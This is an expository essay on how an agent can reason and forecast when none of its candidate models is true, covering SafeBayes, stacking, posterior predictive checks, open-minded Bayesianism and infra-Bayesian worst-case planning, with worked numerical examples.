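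In the simplest version, a computer tosses a fair coin for each data point. On heads, it picks x at random between −1 and 1 and sets y to noise around zero. On tails, it sets both x and y to 0. The candidates are polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and their only false assumption is that the amount of noise is the same at every x. The best possible curve is the flat line y = 0, which belongs to the simplest class. With 100 data points, Bayesian averaging still produced a curve that was far from flat.

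In the main experiment, the output depended on four inputs, and the agent could use up to 50. Over the first 100 observations, the Bayesian average had about three times the squared error of the best candidate. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the agent could use up to 100 inputs. When the noise was constant, the extra inputs did no harm. Akaike's criterion, the Bayesian information criterion and several forms of cross-validation also had serious problems with these data.

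The trouble arises because a mixture of complicated curves can forecast better than any single candidate. Each candidate has one noise level, so even its best compromise is too wide at zero and too narrow elsewhere. In the mixture, the many points at zero keep the curves close together there, while elsewhere they spread apart. The agent's uncertainty about the curve therefore makes its forecasts narrow at zero and wider elsewhere, which resembles the uneven noise.

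This imitation can raise the mixture's logarithmic score even if its average curve is wrong. Suppose half of the points are at zero, and the mixture's variance there is a tenth of the best candidate's. This raises its score at those points by ½ × ln 10, or 1.15. At the other points, suppose its variance is the same as the best candidate's but its average curve is off by one of that candidate's standard deviations, which lowers its score by 0.5. The mixture then scores 0.33 higher per observation than the best candidate, although its squared error is 50% higher.

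An agent can notice that none of its candidate models is true by tracking how much better their mixture forecasts than the best of them. If one candidate were true and the agent's prior were right, the probability that the mixture would lead the true model by at least K natural units would be at most e^−K. In one run, after about 90 observations, the mixture led the best candidate by more than 30 natural units, which would have a probability below e^−30, or about one in ten trillion.

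Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

If η is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and if η is 0, the agent ignores the data. An η of 0.5 would reduce the 20-bit lead of the 0.8 coin to 10 bits, or about 1,000 to one.

Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each of a range of values, it goes through the record in order and scores each candidate's own forecast of the next observation, rather than the averaged forecast. It then averages those scores, using the current posterior as weights. Disagreement between the candidates can't raise this average, so the method favours values of η that put the weight on candidates that forecast well individually. It chose an η of about 0.4 for the polynomials, and the resulting curve was close to flat. Choosing η by marginal likelihood failed, because the marginal likelihood is higher when the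 mixture imitates the noise.

In these experiments, SafeBayes was much better than Bayes' rule when the noise varied and only slightly worse when it didn't. But Grünwald and van Ommen advise an agent that cares only about the logarithmic score to use ordinary Bayesian averaging instead, so the agent has to know what it wants from its forecasts. They call their example "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. If the agent suspects that the noise varies, adding a class of models with varying noise would address the cause directly.

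### Choosing weights by predictive performance

Stacking, by contrast, takes advantage of the fact that a mixture can be better than all of its members. It gives up on asking which model is true and looks for the weights that make the combined forecast as good as possible. Yao and colleagues choose weights that sum to 1 and maximise

sum over observations i of log[sum over models k of w_k × p_k(y_i)]

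Here w_k is the weight of model k, and p_k(y_i) is the probability that model k assigns to observation i after training on all the other observations, as in leave-one-out cross-validation.

With the 0.2 and 0.8 coins, the best weights make the combined chance of heads equal to the observed proportion. If 10,000 tosses give 5,050 heads, stacking gives the 0.8 coin a weight of 0.508 and forecasts heads with probability 0.505. Bayesian averaging favours the 0.8 coin by 200 bits, so it forecasts heads with probability 0.8.

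Yao and colleagues compared the methods on numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidates were bell curves with the same standard deviation and whole-number means from 1 to 8. The candidate with a mean of 3 is the closest, and its log-likelihood advantage over the candidate with a mean of 4 averages 0.1 natural units per observation. After 100 observations, the odds in its favor are typically about 22,000 to one, so Bayesian averaging bases its forecast almost entirely on that candidate.

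Stacking kept a combination of candidates. With a weight of 0.6 on the candidate at 3 and 0.4 on the candidate at 4, the forecast has the correct mean of 3.4 and diverges from the truth by about 0.016 bits, compared with 0.115 bits for the candidate at 3 alone. In 500 simulations, stacking had a better average logarithmic score than Bayesian averaging except in very small samples.

Yao and colleagues then added copies of the candidate at 4. Each copy received its own share of the prior, so the Bayesian forecast moved towards 4 and got worse. Stacking depends only on which forecasts the agent can form by combining candidates, so the copies did not change its forecast. This matters if a language model proposes the candidates, because it may write nearly the same program many times.

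Even the best weights can't make the combination exactly right in this example, because a mixture of bell curves centred on 3 and 4 is always wider than a single bell curve centred on 3.4. Yao and colleagues pointed out that weighted sums can't reproduce a truth that arises in some other way, and Yoo (2018) repeats the point in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. Stacking can also be unstable when data are scarce. Yao and colleagues found that the leave-one-out estimates were poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

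Stacking weights are also easy to misread as the probability that each model is true. With the fair coin, stacking gives the 0.2 and 0.8 coins about half of the weight each. An agent that read these weights as a 50% chance of each coin would expect about 20 or about 80 heads in the next 100 tosses, but about 50 is by far the most likely result.

### Checking a model against the data

SafeBayes and stacking make better use of the candidates the agent already has. The agent has to compare its models with the data, not only with each other, to find out whether it needs new ones.

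Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks. The agent draws parameter values from its posterior, uses them to simulate a new record of the same size, and repeats this many times. It then checks whether the real record looks like the simulated ones. For example, the agent that saw 55 heads in 100 tosses is almost certain of the 0.8 coin. Records simulated with that coin have about 80 heads, and only about one in 70 million has 55 or fewer. The agent can therefore reject its favourite model without having a replacement. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics around 1900, when Newtonian theory had clear problems but no one yet had an alternative.

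They used such checks in their own field to study how income affected voting in American states. Their initial model let some states be more Republican than others but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted the model's predictions against survey responses, the fit was poor. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they later added ethnic groups, that model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

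The errors a check can detect depend on which statistic the agent compares. Suppose the agent's only model class contains coins of every bias, and the record alternates between heads and tails for 100 tosses. The agent will settle on a bias near 0.5, and both the real and the simulated records will have about 50 heads. But the real record has 99 switches between heads and tails, while the simulated ones have about 50 and rarely more than 65.

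The number of heads could hardly have exposed a problem here, because the agent had already used it to choose the bias. Critics therefore worry that posterior predictive checks use the same data twice and miss too many faults. Gelman and Shalizi acknowledge this dispute but point out that both sides want a way to reject a model without having a specific alternative. But with enough data, almost any false model will fail some check. Gelman and Shalizi reply that the aim is to find the faults that would spoil the conclusions the agent wants to draw. The agent must therefore know what it wants to conclude before it can choose a good check.

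### None of the above

Bayes' rule is hard to apply if the agent adds a "none of the above" candidate, which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Its likelihood would be an average over all the models that nobody has thought of, and nobody can say what those models predict or how to weight them.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions, and a 20% chance otherwise. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so the evidence favours "careless" by 3.2 million to one.

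Now suppose the inspector had given the catch-all a prior of 1% and divided the rest equally between the two kinds of kitchen. Its posterior probability depends almost entirely on a number that the inspector has to make up:

| Assumed probability of five positives under the catch-all | Posterior probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 1/32 | 66% |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.006% |

Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore don't assign the catch-all a number. In one version of their open-minded Bayesianism, the catch-all's prior and likelihood remain symbols in the formulas. In the other, the agent states every probability on the condition that its list is complete. In both versions, the agent can still compare the hypotheses on the list, because the unknown terms cancel. The inspector can say that "careless" is 3.2 million times as probable as "careful", but not how probable either is.

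The five positive results make the inspector think of a new hypothesis, that the test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. Ordinary Bayesian updating cannot add it, because a hypothesis outside the original set has a probability of zero. In the open-minded version, the new hypothesis takes its prior from the catch-all, and the ratio between the old hypotheses' probabilities stays the same. The inspector then counts the old test results as evidence for the new hypothesis. Even with a prior of only 1 in 1,000, contamination has a posterior probability of 86%, given that one of the three hypotheses is true.

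This seems the right conclusion for the inspector, but counting old evidence in this way can be dangerous. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that an agent that does so loses the usual guarantee that its forecasts will come to agree with the true hypothesis. Suppose a fair coin has been tossed 20 times, and someone proposes a model that gives those exact results a probability of 1 and predicts heads on the next toss. Even with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the new model is favored over the fair-coin model by about 1,000 to one. Once it fails, someone can propose another model that fits the longer record. An agent that keeps accepting such proposals will do no better than Gilboa and Samuelson's agent, which chose models by fit alone.

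The paper restores a form of the guarantee with a forward-looking version, which sets a new hypothesis's likelihood on past data equal to the probability that the agent itself had given those data. Fitting the old record therefore doesn't count in the new hypothesis's favor, and only new observations can support it. The same rule applies to the food inspector's idea, so the inspector would have to run more tests to support it. An agent might reasonably treat the two cases differently, since people knew about contaminated test strips long before the inspector's visit, whereas someone built the coin model from the record itself.

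The rule that old ratios stay the same is also open to question. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that it isn't a general requirement for growing awareness, which means coming to consider possibilities one had not thought of before. Suppose a detective thinks the butler and the gardener are equally likely to have committed a burglary, then realises that the burglar might have come in through the garden shed. This adds unknown outsiders to the list of suspects, but it may also make the gardener more suspicious than the butler. In that case, it would be a mistake to add the outsiders and still treat the butler and the gardener as equally likely.

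### Planning for the worst case

An agent may understand part of its world well and have no usable model of the rest. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to reason about this case without inventing probabilities for the unknown part. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop it, explained the idea to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

In one example, an agent sees one bit a day. The even-numbered bits follow a pattern that the agent could learn, but it has no good model of the odd-numbered ones. Kosoy points out that an ordinary Bayesian agent's wrong assumptions about the odd bits can stop it from learning the pattern in the even ones.

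To see how, suppose the even bits are always 1 and the odd bits are 1 with a probability of 0.8. The agent has two models:

| Model | Even bits | Odd bits | Average gain over the other model, per pair of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 1 | 1 with probability 0.1 | 1 bit from the even bits |
| B | Fair coin | 1 with probability 0.9 | 1.9 bits from the odd bits |

Model B therefore gains 0.9 bits on model A with each pair. After 20 pairs its lead averages 18 bits, or about 270,000 to one. The agent ends up treating the even bits as coin tosses, although model A has predicted every one of them correctly.

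An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. One such set contains every distribution in which the even bits are always 1, whatever happens to the odd bits. (The set must be convex, which means that a weighted average of any two members is also a member.) The agent works out the expected utility of each plan under every distribution in the set, and picks the plan whose lowest expected utility is highest:

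choose the plan that maximises [minimum over distributions in the set of expected utility]

Suppose the agent can bet on any bit, winning 1 if the bit is 1 and losing 1 otherwise. A bet on an even-numbered bit is worth 1 under every distribution in the set, so the agent takes it. A bet on an odd-numbered bit is worth −1 in the worst case, so the agent declines. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case value it planned for.

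Filan asked what the agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy answered that averaging gives a single distribution again, so the agent would need a prior that matches the environment, as a Bayesian agent does. An agent that averaged over the odd bits might treat them as fair coin tosses, and its guarantees would not cover a world in which two-thirds of them are 0.

Kosoy also wants to use infra-Bayesianism when the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent. The agent can't have an exact model of this environment, because the agent would have to simulate the predictor while the predictor simulates the agent. But the agent may still be able to describe a set of distributions that includes the true one.

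Planning for the worst case can make an agent too cautious. Suppose a bet on an odd bit wins 10 if the bit is 1 and loses 1 if it is 0. If the chance of a 1 is 0.8, the bet gains 7.8 on average, but an agent that allows for every possible sequence of odd bits will decline it. The agent would accept if it allowed only for possibilities in which the chance of a 1 is always at least 0.5. But a set of possibilities that is too small may leave out the truth, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The agent still has to judge what is possible, though less precisely than a Bayesian prior requires.

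### Acting on worldviews that cannot be merged

Sometimes an agent can't put its models into one set of probability distributions. Two scientific schools or political outlooks may differ in their concepts and questions, and each may be right about some things. Because they are not mutually exclusive, it makes little sense to divide a probability of 1 between them. One proposal is to work out what the agent should do under each worldview, and then combine the policies instead of the beliefs.

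Suppose a town has 10 million dollars to spend on preventing floods. One adviser blames the river and wants higher banks, while another blames the drains and wants new pipes. The mayor has no time to combine their views into one theory, but trusts the river adviser somewhat more. The mayor could give the river adviser control of 6 million and the drainage adviser 4 million. Each would pay for the most useful work first, so the town may get much of what both advisers wanted.

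Under this proposal, the mayor should trust advisers according to how good their advice is rather than how accurate their probabilities are. An adviser who is 99% sure when 80% would be justified will get a poor logarithmic score, but the advice is just as good if the overconfidence doesn't change which projects the adviser ranks highest.

However, the quality of advice is harder to measure than the accuracy of forecasts. The town can compare both advisers' forecasts with what happens, but it sees the results of only the projects it pays for. Some policies also can't be divided, since part of a dam is useless. The advisers would then have to bargain, and one might accept the dam in return for control of next year's budget. To find a good bargain, each needs to understand what the other cares about and expects to happen, but the mayor turned to this method because nobody had time to work that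 out.
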